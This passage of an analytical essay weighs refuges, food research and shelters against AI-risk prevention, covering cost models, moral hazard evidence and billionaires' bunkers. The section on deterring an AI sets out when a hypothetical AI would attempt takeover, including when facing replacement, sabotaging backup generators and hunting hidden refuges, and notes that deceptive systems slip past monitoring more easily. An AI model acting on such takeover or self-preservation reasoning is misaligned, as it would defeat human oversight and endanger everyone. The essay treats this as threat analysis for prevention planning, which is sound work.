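The next dollar spent on food research did 400 times as much good as a dollar spent on AI safety in the survey version, and 100 times as much in Sandberg's. For the 100-millionth dollar, the ratios fell to 6 and 4. Food research was more cost-effective in 98 to 99 percent of the simulations for the next dollar, and in 84 to 93 percent for the 100-millionth. Denkenberger and colleagues had to set three inputs to pessimistic values in the survey version, and five in Sandberg's, to make AI safety the better use of the next dollar.

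Those percentages are outputs of the model, and the paper warns that uncertainty about the model and its underlying theory is very large. The survey went to 32 people and eight replied. Four of the eight were affiliated with ALLFED, the organisation that ran the survey and researches these foods, and two had co-written the paper. The wording also assumed that nuclear war would reduce humanity's potential and that preparation would help. The most striking weakness is that the two versions' estimates of the long-term harm from a 10 percent food shock differ by a factor of more than 400.

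The model also treats the two dangers as independent. But a nuclear war might stop anyone from building advanced AI, and advanced AI would make food research useless, either by destroying humanity or by providing better technology.

Several of the AI inputs now look doubtful. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10 percent existential risk from AI over the next century, which they say is close to their own. Ord's estimate is about twice the average in the food model.

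Spending has probably grown too. The food paper put AI safety funding at about $10 million a year, while Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic AI risk at less than $100 million, although the estimate they cite is for 2020. But the food model already included $3 billion in total spending on AI safety. At $100 million a year, reaching that total would take 30 years, and *AI 2027* forecasts that AI will be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027. The model assumes logarithmic returns, so the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent. If the total were only $1 billion when dangerous systems arrived, each extra dollar for AI safety would be worth three times as much as in the model.

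Early arrival would also shorten the useful life of the food research. The table shows the effect of changing these assumptions cumulatively, one at a time. Each number is the good a dollar does in food research divided by the good it does in AI safety.

| | Next dollar, survey | Next dollar, Sandberg | 100-millionth dollar, survey | 100-millionth dollar, Sandberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 400 | 100 | 6 | 4 |
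| AI risk is 10% | 200 | 50 | 3 | 2 |
| AI safety has received $1 billion | 67 | 17 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Food research is useful for only 5 years | 17 | 1.1 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

These adjustments are rough, and other adjustments would have the opposite effect. For example, the survey version counts only wars between the United States and Russia that start by mistake. Still, the case for spending the first few million dollars on food research is much stronger than the case for spending the whole $100 million.

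Less of this applies after a loss of control to AI, because the foods were chosen for a world whose factories still work. The AI half of the model is more useful here, since it gives a rough price for prevention. Assuming that each new safety researcher eventually leads to 2.3 researchers in the field, counting the first, and that returns are logarithmic, $1 billion would avert about 2.5 percent of the AI risk. The refuge achieves the same reduction in the optimistic case, and Turchin and Green estimate that rebuilding an old submarine as a refuge would also cost $1 billion. So even on optimistic assumptions the refuge only matches prevention, and that is without counting the crew's pay. But the 3 percent figure behind the price of prevention has a range of 0.1 to 10 percent, so that price could be far higher or lower.

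### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis would pay for

Governments often judge a safety measure by comparing its cost with what citizens would pay to lower their own risk of dying. Shulman and Thornley argue that this test justifies much more spending on prevention, even if future generations are given no weight. They consider only disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. Using Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they calculate a risk of about 1.85 percent per decade, which gives the average American about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a disaster within ten years.

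They then consider a package of measures that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over a decade. Most of the money would go on pandemics, with up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. If the package cut the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points, it would save 181,500 American lives on average. With the lowest official value for a life, $7 million, and a steep discount of 7 percent a year for ten years, the benefit is

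181,500 × $7 million ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

On the assumptions Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. The weak point is the 0.1 percentage point cut in risk. They defend it by asking readers to imagine an enormous number of worlds like ours and accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This restates the claim more vividly but gives no evidence for it. The package would still break even at a cut of about 0.06 points, so there is some room for error.

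A refuge does very badly on the same test. If it held 150 people and never failed, it would save about 1.5 lives per decade on average, since each resident would otherwise have had about a 1 percent chance of dying. The US Department of Transportation's main figure is $11.8 million a life, which makes that benefit worth about $18 million. A $1 billion submarine would cost more than 50 times as much.

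Shulman and Thornley therefore class refuges as "pure longtermist goods", which do little for people alive today but improve humanity's long-term prospects. They don't think governments should build refuges regardless of public opinion. A government that gave overwhelming weight to future generations might cut pensions and medical care to fund underground colonies, and voters would soon remove it. They propose instead that governments count what citizens would willingly pay because of their moral beliefs. The US Department of Justice has done something similar, counting what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year each for refuges, which is a hypothetical figure, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them.

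### How much the future counts

The four-probability model can show how much weight on the future a refuge needs. Let V be the value of humanity's future, measured in present lives, and suppose that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive now. In the optimistic case, the refuge protects 0.25 percent of V, while prevention protects 0.1 percent of both V and the 8 billion. The refuge is better if

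0.0025 V > 0.001 × (V + 8 billion)

which means that V must exceed about 5.3 billion. Somebody who thinks that losing the whole future would be as bad as 6 billion deaths today should prefer the refuge, and somebody who puts it at 4 billion should prefer prevention. In the pessimistic case no value of V is high enough, because prevention protects the future better as well. Caring about future generations is therefore necessary to justify a refuge on these figures, but it is not sufficient.

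People's views on whether extinction is uniquely bad are easy to shift. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23 percent of respondents judged it uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. The share rose to 50 percent when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. The value placed on future lives also depends heavily on the discount rate. At 7 percent a year, a life saved a century from now counts for less than one eight-hundredth of a life saved today, and at 2 percent it counts for about a seventh.

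For those who do value the distant future, the next question is whether humanity would recover from a disaster without help. GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* argues that recovery is more likely than not but far from certain, because nobody fully understands what caused the scientific and social progress of recent centuries. Few past disasters are good tests. The Black Death killed between 17 and 45 percent of the world's people, but it came before that progress began. The 1918 flu and the two world wars each killed about 5 percent or less. A disaster that struck the main centres of science might stop teachers from passing on their skills to students, and a long stall would leave humanity exposed to the next catastrophe.

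If this is right, d could be higher than Beckstead's arguments suggest, and preserving knowledge and industry could matter as well as keeping people alive. For most dangers, a disaster that kills hundreds of millions of people is much more likely than extinction. GiveWell suggests AI may be an exception, because a superintelligence might seek out the survivors.

### What Beckstead would fund first

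Beckstead thinks refuges would have an unimpressive cost per life saved, though conceivably an impressive cost per future generation allowed to exist. He conjectures that three other measures would do more to prevent a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers: ordinary work on biosecurity and nuclear security, adding to the general stock of skills, equipment and food that survivors would need, and testing ways to increase food production quickly in a crisis. He does not argue for this ranking in detail, but the ranking follows from his view that, after most disasters, a refuge would hold only a tiny share of the surviving people and supplies.

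General stocks might do better, partly because tools and food spread over 1,000 towns are much harder to lose than those in one shelter. If that raised s in the model from 10 to 90 percent and nothing else changed, the gain would rise from 0.01 to 0.09 percent, almost level with the prevention programme. The stocks would also save far more lives. They would still fail against an AI that went from town to town destroying them.

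None of the three measures deals with a runaway AI, which Beckstead had already set aside as overkill. By his reasoning, only prevention is worth funding against that danger. The second and third measures would matter if food and power were scarce after humans defeated the AI or it failed by itself.

### Dividing a budget between prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, argue for spending on several defences at once. A danger causes extinction only if it gets past prevention, then past the response that tries to keep it from becoming global, and finally past resilience, which lets some people survive and rebuild. The probability of extinction is

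p = c × g × e

where c is the chance of a catastrophe, g the chance that a catastrophe becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone. (Here p means the chance of extinction, not of catastrophe.) Halving any of the three halves p, so money should go wherever a halving is cheapest. As the easy improvements run out in one layer, another becomes the better buy, and a large enough budget should therefore cover all three. A small budget may run out before that point. Denkenberger and colleagues take the argument to mean that equal funding is usually best, which goes further than the original.

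The formula also gives a reason to neglect a layer that almost always fails. If e is 50 percent, raising the chance that someone survives from 50 to 75 percent halves the total risk. If e is 99 percent, doubling the chance of survival from 1 to 2 percent cuts the total risk by only about 1 percent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues place a hostile AI among the dangers in which somebody deliberately tries to reach everyone, and note that such an enemy can anticipate survival plans. They still suggest that permanently occupied underground refuges might help against these dangers. Under their formula, such refuges are a reasonable investment only if the AI is not very capable.

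Spending on one layer can also make another less valuable. Shulman and Thornley give an example in which safer research would halve the chance that an engineered disease escapes, and early detection would halve the chance that an escaped disease becomes an existential catastrophe. Either measure alone cuts a 1 percent risk to 0.5 percent, but adding the second saves only another 0.25 points. In the same way, prevention that halved the chance of an AI catastrophe would halve the value of a refuge. (The influence could also run the other way, if visible shelters changed public support for prevention.)

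Prevention may also reduce the value of a refuge by changing which catastrophes remain. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that if a measure mainly prevents disasters from which humanity could recover, the chance of recovering from the rest falls even though total risk has fallen. Suppose there are ten equally likely AI catastrophes and humanity would recover from five of them. Prevention removes three of those five and one of the others. The number of permanent losses falls from five to four, but the share of catastrophes that allow recovery also falls, from 50 to 33 percent. This pattern seems likely for AI because monitoring and testing should catch careless systems more easily than deceptive ones, and a refuge has the best chance of outlasting the careless ones.

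Recovery preparations regain some of that value if they also help after other disasters. Suppose there is a 3 percent chance of a catastrophic engineered pandemic, the minimum that Shulman and Thornley use for this century. If i and s are 50 percent for a pandemic and d is 10 percent, a refuge gains 0.075 percent from pandemics, compared with 0.01 percent from AI in the pessimistic case. The total is close to the 0.1 percent from AI prevention, but nearly nine-tenths of it comes from pandemics. War and crop failures strengthen the case for food stocks in the same way. Denkenberger and colleagues cite an estimate of $0.20 to $400 per life saved for research on feeding people after a 10 percent food shock, compared with $16 to $12,000 for AI safety when only people alive today count.

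The shared benefits don't cover everything that an AI catastrophe requires. A pandemic refuge needs air filters and a permanent population, but it doesn't need to hide, and its machines can contain ordinary software. Only the AI risk could justify the extra cost of secrecy and trustworthy equipment. Adding a workshop of hand tools to an existing refuge might cost little. Building the whole refuge so that no supplier, employee or bank had a record of it would cost much more, and the secrecy would help only if an AI was searching for it.

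## Do visible preparations weaken or strengthen prevention?

Comparing the cost of shelters with the cost of prevention assumes that building shelters doesn't change support for prevention. Even a small error in that assumption can cancel the benefit of shelters. In the optimistic case, a shelter removes 2.5 percent of the risk of permanent loss, but it does no good overall if complacency raises the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 to about 10.3 percent. In the pessimistic case, a rise to 10.01 percent is enough.

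Preparations could also make people keener on prevention. How much effort they think prevention deserves depends roughly on

V = c × r × L

where c is how likely they think a catastrophe is, r is the share of that risk they think prevention would remove, and L is how much they expect to lose if the catastrophe happens.

Moral hazard lowers L, because people who have something to fall back on take more risks or do less to prevent them. Fatalism lowers r, because people see a shelter programme as a sign that officials expect the disaster and can't stop it. Alarm raises c, because the same programme makes the danger seem real. Alarm and fatalism can occur together. If a programme doubled c but cut r to a third of its earlier value, V would fall by a third. If r fell only to three-quarters of its earlier value, V would rise by half.

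Moral hazard should be strongest when the fallback seems reliable and protects the people who are taking the risk. A refuge for 150 people barely changes L for anyone else, so it should cause little moral hazard unless the public overestimates it. Food stocks that could feed a whole country during a shutdown would lower L much more. Fatalism should dominate when people see nothing they can do, and alarm should dominate when the danger is new to them and someone offers a believable way to prevent it.

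### The argument over fallout shelters

In July 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, President Kennedy urged Americans to prepare for fallout. American Heritage's *When Bunkers Last in the Backyard Bloom'd* recounts that the speech terrified people and nothing had made nuclear war seem more real than the talk of shelters. That September, in a letter printed in Life magazine, *How You Can Survive Fallout*, Kennedy (1961) defended civil defence on the grounds that the decision to go to war was "not ours alone". By January, Life was warning of "added danger" in an over-ambitious programme, according to Susquehanna University's *Fallout Shelters*.

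Time's *Civil Defense Coffins or Shields* describes the main objections in early 1962. Some critics feared a national "groundhog psychology", and others thought too much "shelter rattling" might provoke the Soviet Union. Some supporters replied that shelters would deter an attack. Time thought both sides had missed the point that shelters could save lives, and called cheap ones "a modest insurance for everyone".

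The argument returned two decades later. Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 report for the US Congress, describes the fear that civil defence would make people see nuclear war as "survivable" rather than "unthinkable". In 1982 President Reagan proposed spending $4.2 billion over seven years on shelters and evacuation plans. Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense* supported the plan, arguing that war was more likely if only the Soviet Union could protect its people.

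Surveys give some support to the idea that shelters alarm people, but the alarm did not last. *The American Public and the Fallout-Shelter Issue* (Levine and Modell, 1964) reports on 1,828 interviews in nine north-eastern communities in early 1963. About six in ten people with an opinion favoured shelters, but only three respondents brought up the need for them unprompted. People who worried more about war favoured shelters more, and support rose during the interview after a series of questions about nuclear war. Fear therefore seems to have increased demand for shelters, but these results don't show whether shelters increased fear or whether fear increased support for arms control.

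A false sense of security did not depend on shelters either. Few people had one, yet 71 percent believed that the United States could successfully defend itself against a nuclear missile attack. People who had built shelters were readier than others to accept armed force as a tool of policy, but just as keen on a strong world organisation to limit its use. They may well have held these views before they built. The evidence also suggests that a private shelter is a weak signal, since almost all the builders' neighbours were indifferent to it.

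By 1987 the public had heard the arguments for decades. *Some Issues in Emergency Management* (Nehnevajsa, 1987) reports a telephone survey that asked 1,595 Americans about several of them.

| Claim about civil defence | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| It makes people complacent and nuclear war more acceptable | 22% | 71% |
| It increases anxiety and fear | 30% | 64% |
| It makes war likelier by signalling that America is preparing to start one | 9% | 84% |
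| It makes arms control harder | 15% | 75% |
| It helps deterrence and makes war less likely | 48% | 44% |

The federal emergency agency paid for this survey, and the answers are opinions about how other people would react. Nehnevajsa regretted not asking whether respondents themselves would become complacent or anxious. More usefully, the survey found that respondents thought the best protection would raise the share of Americans who survived a nuclear attack from about a quarter to over half, but most still put prevention first, preferring arms control to civil defence by 64 to 28 percent when they had to choose.

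Fatalism was common, but little evidence suggests that shelters caused it. Gizmodo's *How Americans of the 1960s Really Felt About Nuclear Fallout* reports that 35 percent of respondents agreed that the fate of the world was up to God and that man could not protect himself. In a 1987 survey by Nehnevajsa, 36 percent said that life after a nuclear attack would not be worth living. Neither survey compared places with and without a shelter programme.

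The history of civil defense policy doesn't settle whether visible preparations weaken or strengthen prevention. Kennedy's administration gave up on family shelters within half a year and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests in 1963, but the Cuban missile crisis is a more likely reason for the treaty than the shelters. The clearest case of alarm turning into support for prevention came in the 1980s, when some towns refused to take part in Reagan's evacuation planning and used the plans to campaign against nuclear weapons. The United States never built enough shelters to show whether they would make its leaders reckless with nuclear weapons, and Switzerland, which did build enough, had no nuclear weapons.

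### Seat belts and car insurance

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, and that this cancelled out the lives saved. Later research is mixed. *Navigating the ‘moral hazard’ argument in synthetic biology’s application* reviews some of it and finds no evidence that seat-belt laws lead to riskier driving. But one study of car insurance found that each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers went with a 2 percent rise in road deaths, and the link was especially strong where drivers did not have to pay for accidents they caused.

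Shelters may do little to make ordinary people careless about AI, since people would still want to avoid a disaster, just as drivers wearing seat belts still want to avoid a crash. The greater danger is that public preparations could act as insurance for AI companies, which would profit from releasing risky systems while the government pays for the grain stores and backup power that would limit the damage. A government could reduce that danger by charging AI companies for the preparations, with higher charges for riskier systems.

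### Geoengineering and emissions

The most thorough tests of moral hazard concern solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Many people fear that the prospect of it will weaken efforts to cut emissions.

In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) tested whether learning about geoengineering makes people less willing to support climate action. They had 2,284 Americans read about geoengineering, ordinary ways to cut emissions, or racism. Everyone could then give up to 30 pence of real money to charity and click on links to petitions. In the geoengineering group, 15.4 percent gave to a climate charity, compared with 14.3 and 14.8 percent in the other two, and the differences in petition clicks were just as small.

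Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo conclude that there is no detectable moral hazard, but their test could miss a fairly large effect. About 15 percent of people donated, and the test rules out only changes of more than about 5 percentage points, or a third of that share. Detecting a fall from 15 to 13.5 percent would usually take about 8,500 people in each group.

A much larger experiment on Facebook reached about 340,000 people. *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement* (Merk and Wagner, 2024) found that posts about geoengineering neither increased nor reduced support for an environmental charity compared with ordinary climate posts. The exception was an extremely worded post that called geoengineering "Big Oil's latest excuse", which increased engagement among conservatives, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail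 climate action?* (2024).

SRM360's *Navigating Plan C* describes a study that found moral hazard when a text presented geoengineering as a great solution that left little else to do, but not when the description was neutral. People once worried that adapting to climate change, for example by building flood barriers, would also weaken efforts to prevent it, but adaptation is now an accepted part of climate policy. That is encouraging for measures such as local food stocks, which are more like flood barriers than geoengineering.

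The quality of the fallback seems to matter most. In *Climate Intervention and Mitigation* (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2026), people played a game in which they could pay to cut emissions. Players generally cooperated more on cutting emissions when geoengineering was available, but they cut less as the technology became more effective and its results more certain. Players who stood to gain most from geoengineering tended to cut less, while those it might harm cut more to reduce the need for it.

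This pattern fits the V formula. A poor fallback mainly reminds people of the danger, while a good one lowers the loss they expect. Today's plans for recovering from a loss of control to AI are so uncertain that they should cause more alarm than complacency. The balance could shift toward complacency if engineers showed that a country could safely run without networks for a year.

Even a perfectly rational government might do less to prevent a catastrophe if it had prepared to recover from one. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026) presents an economic model in which geoengineering lowers temperatures, which reduces the optimal carbon tax and so raises emissions. In the model, geoengineering that could never fail or stop would also suppress research into green energy and carbon removal. A country that could survive an AI shutdown might similarly accept the risks of developing more dangerous AI.

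The public may also be the wrong group to study. In an online comment on *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* (2025), Olaf Corry objected that public opinion may not decide whether countries cut emissions. The same is true of AI, where a few companies and governments make most of the decisions. No experiment has measured how a fallback would affect their decisions.

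### What warnings about AI do to people

Warnings can quickly raise concern, at least among people new to the subject. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares co-wrote. Among those who knew little about the topic, 60 percent raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised their estimate, and 20 percent of them lowered it. Afterwards, 96 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. But the respondents had chosen to attend, and agreeing with a statement takes no effort.

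Other audiences changed their views less. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts who read articles about AI safety became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to be sure of. *The As-If Machine* (2026) used AI to help people imagine how two long-term risks might affect their own lives. The risks felt much closer to participants, but their attitudes changed less reliably.

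Stronger feelings about a threat do not reliably lead people to act on it. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), American parents received letters about climate change written as if by people in the future. The letters increased empathy but did not consistently change behaviour. Each parent saw two contrasting futures, and the researchers suspect that this made the good one seem less achievable. A campaign for shelters could have the same problem, because it asks people to picture prevention failing.

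Nobody seems to have tested how AI shelters or archives affect support for prevention. A researcher could give all participants the same account of AI risk, tell some about a refuge and others about a plan to keep food and power running, and then compare how many in each group donate to a campaign for stricter AI laws.

### Is resilience a distraction?

The AI safety researcher Krueger (2026) would put prevention first even if preparations had no effect on public opinion. Asked how society could become more resilient to AI, he answered that all other efforts at resilience "are meaningless if humanity goes extinct", an outcome he thinks could be more likely than not. He mainly calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. He argues that other measures might reduce the risk, but not to an acceptable level.

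Krueger's argument is convincing for preparations that assume people will survive, such as retraining workers, but less so for a refuge, which is meant to make extinction less likely. To dismiss refuges too, he also has to assume that they would almost never survive the AI. His argument is strongest as a warning about distraction, since a minister who spends a year on grain stores has less time to negotiate a ban.

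Gruetzemacher recommends resilience partly because it is politically easier than slowing AI development. That is an advantage if a ban is unachievable, but the same ease could create moral hazard in politics, because a government under pressure to restrict AI could announce backup generators instead.

### Could resilience deter an AI?

Gruetzemacher argues that preparation can itself be a form of prevention. An AI considering a takeover would face more uncertainty if society could survive a drastic shutdown. The threat of a shutdown also has to be credible, and it is more credible if food stocks and backup power make leaders more willing to order one.

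Suppose the AI gives a value of W to a successful takeover, F to a failed one and S to leaving humans in charge. It gains from trying only if its chance of success, q, satisfies

q > (S − F) / (W − F)

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed attempt at 0 and not trying at 60. It would try only if its chance of success were above 60 percent, so preparations that cut that chance from 70 to 50 percent would deter it. But if its developers were about to replace it, the value of not trying might fall to 5, and it would try even at 50 percent.

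The deterrence argument assumes that the AI knows about the preparations, believes they would work and cares about its odds of success. The first assumption is the safest, since AI systems learn from public text and could read about a public programme. The second is less safe. An AI that had broken into a power company's records might know that the backup generators had failed their last test, even if ministers did not. It might also have sabotaged the generators, and then only humans would believe in the deterrent. Regular, realistic drills would help with both problems. The third assumption fails for an AI that does not plan, and Gruetzemacher accepts that deterrence is irrelevant to accidental loss of control.

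A patient AI might wait until its odds improved, which would still give people more time to discover its aims. The more worrying possibility is that it would attack sooner. If the AI in the example expected its chance of success to fall from 70 to 50 percent once engineers had installed new off switches, it would have a reason to attack before they finished. Critics of "shelter rattling" had a similar fear about the Soviet Union.

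Some preparations deter a takeover better than others. Off switches and food stocks make a takeover more likely to fail, so a government has reason to publicise them while keeping the technical details secret. A refuge has little effect on whether a takeover succeeds, and it needs secrecy to survive.

A government could announce that it had a refuge without revealing the location, but this would not deter an AI the way hidden missile submarines deter attacks. Submarines deter because they can strike back, and a refuge with 150 people, seeds and books could not. The announcement would also give the AI a reason to start searching records for the refuge.

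## Private bunkers of wealthy technologists and the fairness of selective survival

The caution of people who run AI companies matters most, and some of them own shelters or have talked about building one. Critics see these shelters as a way for the owners to save themselves from a danger they helped create. But less has been documented than the headlines suggest, and few of the known preparations were made with AI in mind.

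### What is documented

The best-documented shelter belongs to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the Hawaiian island of Kauai. In December 2023, WIRED reported that his compound would include an underground shelter of about 5,000 square feet with its own energy and food supplies. WIRED also described a blast-resistant door and an escape hatch (Smith, 2024, *Mark Zuckerberg insists the 5,000-square-foot underground structure...*). Zuckerberg acknowledges the structure but disputes its purpose, telling Bloomberg that it was "just like a little shelter" (Lake, 2026, *The Pentagon and Britain are bracing for the power to go out*).

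Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the software company Palantir, is a weaker example. His company applied to build a lodge near the town of Wānaka in New Zealand, although people often say he has a bunker in the country. The lodge would have had 11 guest units, an owner's residence and a meditation building, according to RNZ (2024). DLA Piper's *Environment Court Guidance* (2024) calls it luxury visitor accommodation. A planning panel refused consent in 2022, partly because the 330-metre building would be too visible from a public walking track, NZ Herald reports. The Environment Court rejected an appeal, and by July 2024 the company had not taken the case further.

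The rumour has some basis. In a 2016 New Yorker profile, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he planned to fly with Thiel to Thiel's house in New Zealand if a pandemic came. In 2026 Thiel bought a $12 million mansion in Buenos Aires. The Washington Times (2026) summarises a New York Times report that his reasons were taxes, nuclear war and the risks of AI. New Lines Magazine suggests the move may have nothing to do with fear.

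Altman's preparations are known mainly from that same 2016 profile, in which he listed guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water, gas masks and land in Big Sur, California. A hostile AI was only one of the scenarios he gave, alongside an engineered virus and nuclear war, but Futurism's *Just in Case* presents the stockpile as a resource for an AI catastrophe. Antibiotics and iodide are no use against an AI. According to a Business Insider report reposted by SarkariForms, Altman said in 2023 that none of his structures would help if AI went wrong. He later told the podcaster Theo Von that he had basements of reinforced concrete but nothing he would call a bunker, and that bunkers were on his mind because of war, not AI.

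Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made the remark most directly about AI when he told colleagues in 2023, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI [artificial general intelligence]." The journalist Karen Hao reported this in *Empire of AI*, citing a researcher who was present. An extract quoted on Slashdot adds that two other sources had heard him mention such a bunker often. He said that governments would want the technology so badly that its makers would need protection from them, and that entry would be optional. Neither he nor OpenAI responded when Fortune (2025) asked for comment, and there is no public evidence that anyone built the bunker.

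The most openly described refuge of 2026 is Wamani, a 32,000-hectare ranch in the Argentine province of Mendoza. Its leader, the entrepreneur Martín Varsavsky, bought it with five partners. They have built prefabricated houses, geodesic domes and a runway at a cost of nearly $10 million so far, according to Codreanu in *FT*. Varsavsky is worried about nuclear war. The motives for other purchases are less clear. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, bought 15,000 hectares in Sweden, and Rzeczpospolita's *Miliarderzy z Doliny Krzemowej inwestują w coś bardzo tradycyjnego* (2026) reports much speculation about why.

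Nobody has counted the private bunkers that wealthy technologists own. In 2017 Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, guessed that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had some "apocalypse insurance", but that term could also cover a holiday home with a generator.

### Would they help anyone rebuild?

Most of the known shelters are too small for a lasting population, which supporters of refuges usually think requires at least 80 to 100 people. At 20 square metres a person, Zuckerberg's would hold about 23 people, and Thiel's lodge would have had up to 30 guests and 30 staff. The guests would presumably have been chosen for their company rather than for practical skills such as delivering babies or mending pumps. By contrast, a CBC report quoted in *Quelle surprise that the ultra-rich are prepping for The Big One*, an online discussion, describes commercial bunker communities that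 look for residents with complementary skills.

The land may be more useful than the bunkers. Zuckerberg's holdings on Kauai had grown to more than 2,300 acres by February 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and include a working cattle ranch. On the generous assumption that every acre could grow crops and half a hectare could feed one person, the land would support about 1,900 people. But Kauai has more than 70,000 residents, and Hawaii imports most of its food. If shipping stopped, Zuckerberg would have to share the ranch with a small fraction of his neighbours or defend it against the rest.

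Relations with those neighbours would then matter a great deal, partly because they would be the people who knew how to fish and farm there. Wilkins (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg Used Shell Companies to Bully Native Hawaiians*, recounts how Zuckerberg's companies sued more than 100 families over about eight acres of inherited land. Zuckerberg said in 2017 that he would drop the suits, but people may remember them.

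Varsavsky's plan is more promising because it involves a whole region rather than a small group hiding underground. He hopes the southern end of South America could sustain a complex society after a nuclear war, as Andrés explains in *Los multimillonarios buscaban un plan para el apocalipsis* (2026). Argentina is one of the countries most likely to keep producing food in such a war. The region's farms and towns would be useful for the same reason if an AI did great damage and then failed, whether or not a billionaire owned a ranch there.

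None of these places is hidden, and an AI looking for survivors could find them through news reports. Zuckerberg's workers sign nondisclosure agreements, and a six-foot wall blocks the view from nearby roads, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Mark Zuckerberg’s Hawaii compound includes a 5,000 sq. ft. underground shelter* (2023), but the compound's location is public knowledge. Thiel's planning application made the site, layout and staffing of his lodge public before construction began. In September 2026 dozens of protesters gathered outside his new house in Buenos Aires, according to Jucan's *Mutarea unui celebru miliardar tech în America de Sud* (2026).

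Owners also have to reach their bunkers. Wamani is more than 9,000 kilometres from San Francisco, and a private jet needs fuel, software that still works and a pilot willing to leave home.

### How to keep the guards

In *Step this way and escape the apocalypse*, the American media theorist Rushkoff describes flying to a remote resort to give what he thought would be a lecture on the future of technology. The fee was about a third of his annual salary as a professor, according to Blätter's *Prepper mit Milliarden* (2025). His audience turned out to be five very rich men from technology investing and hedge funds, at least two of them billionaires. They wanted advice on surviving a collapse, which they called "the event".

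They spent most of their time discussing how to control their guards once money was worthless. One of them had already arranged for a team of former Navy SEALs to come to his compound. The men considered locking up the food with a combination only they knew, making the guards wear disciplinary collars, and replacing the guards with robots. Rushkoff suggested treating the guards very well now, so that they would still be friends later.

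He does not name the men, so nobody can check the story with them, and five investors are too few to generalize from. He also does not say that any of them ran an AI company. But the problem they raised about guards is real. Suppose a bunker holds five years of food for an owner's family of four and 12 guards, or 80 person-years in all. If the guards threw out the family, the same food would last them six years and eight months. To keep them loyal, the owner would need to offer something they valued more than the extra 20 months of food.

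Locking up the food with a combination only the owner knows is a poor way to control the guards, because it gives them a reason to force it out of him, and everyone starves if he dies first. Robot guards would be worse after a loss of control to AI, since the AI might take them over. A human guard with family outside also has a reason to open the door. The arrangement most likely to last would house the guards' families inside and give everyone a say in how to use the supplies. The shelter would then be more like a small village than a private bunker, and recovery needs communities of that kind.

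### May people save themselves?

Hardly anyone objects to modest preparation. The British government's Be Ready campaign, launched in October 2026, asks households to keep enough water, food and cash for three days. RTÉ cites an American government estimate that 20 million Americans consider themselves preppers, and calls basic preparation common sense in a country with regular hurricanes and wildfires. A billionaire's shelter is not wrong just because it is much bigger. Closing it would not save anyone outside, and if it works, it saves people who would otherwise have died. If everyone else is dead, those survivors may be humanity's only chance.

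The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the best-known argument for keeping others out. In his 1974 essay *Lifeboat Ethics*, 50 people sit in a boat with room for 60, while 100 more are in the water. Taking everyone would sink the boat. Hardin would take nobody, because the ten empty places are a safety margin against disease or a bad harvest. He used the comparison to argue against food aid and immigration, where it is doubtful, but it fits a sealed refuge rather well, because one extra person could bring an infection or lead a drone to the entrance.

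The philosopher Onora O'Neill replied a year later in *Lifeboat Earth*. She distinguished lifeboats with enough supplies for everyone aboard from those without, and argued that withholding food in a well-supplied boat is unjustified killing, even if the person withholding it owns it. On that view, a bunker owner may refuse entry if the food would otherwise run out, but not just to live more comfortably. Cases between these two are harder to judge. Someone with ten years of food for his family could feed twice as many people for five, and nobody can know beforehand whether five years will be enough.

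Money spent on private shelters could also have protected more people. Zuckerberg's whole compound reportedly cost $270 million, which would pay for well over 100,000 places in basement shelters at the Swiss charge of 1,400 francs a place. The comparison is a little unfair because most of that money bought land and houses.

### Whether an exit makes developers careless

A different objection applies only to people who create the risk. Diez (2026), in *KI und Ideologiekritik*, complains that a few people are growing rich from what they themselves describe as gambling with everyone's survival. If they can also buy protection, they have less reason to be careful. This moral hazard is more direct than the wider public's, which works through opinion and votes, because the protected people make the dangerous decisions themselves.

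Suppose a developer would gain G from releasing a risky system and lose L in the catastrophe it might cause. If a bunker would save him from that loss with probability e, and he thinks only of himself, he will release the system when the chance of catastrophe, p, satisfies

p < G / (L × (1 − e))

If G is 1 percent of L, a developer without a bunker accepts a risk of up to 1 percent. In the optimistic case for refuges, half of AI catastrophes are intermediate and a refuge survives half of those, so e is 25 percent and a developer with a bunker accepts a risk of up to 1.33 percent. In the pessimistic case, e is 1 percent and the limit rises only to 1.01 percent.

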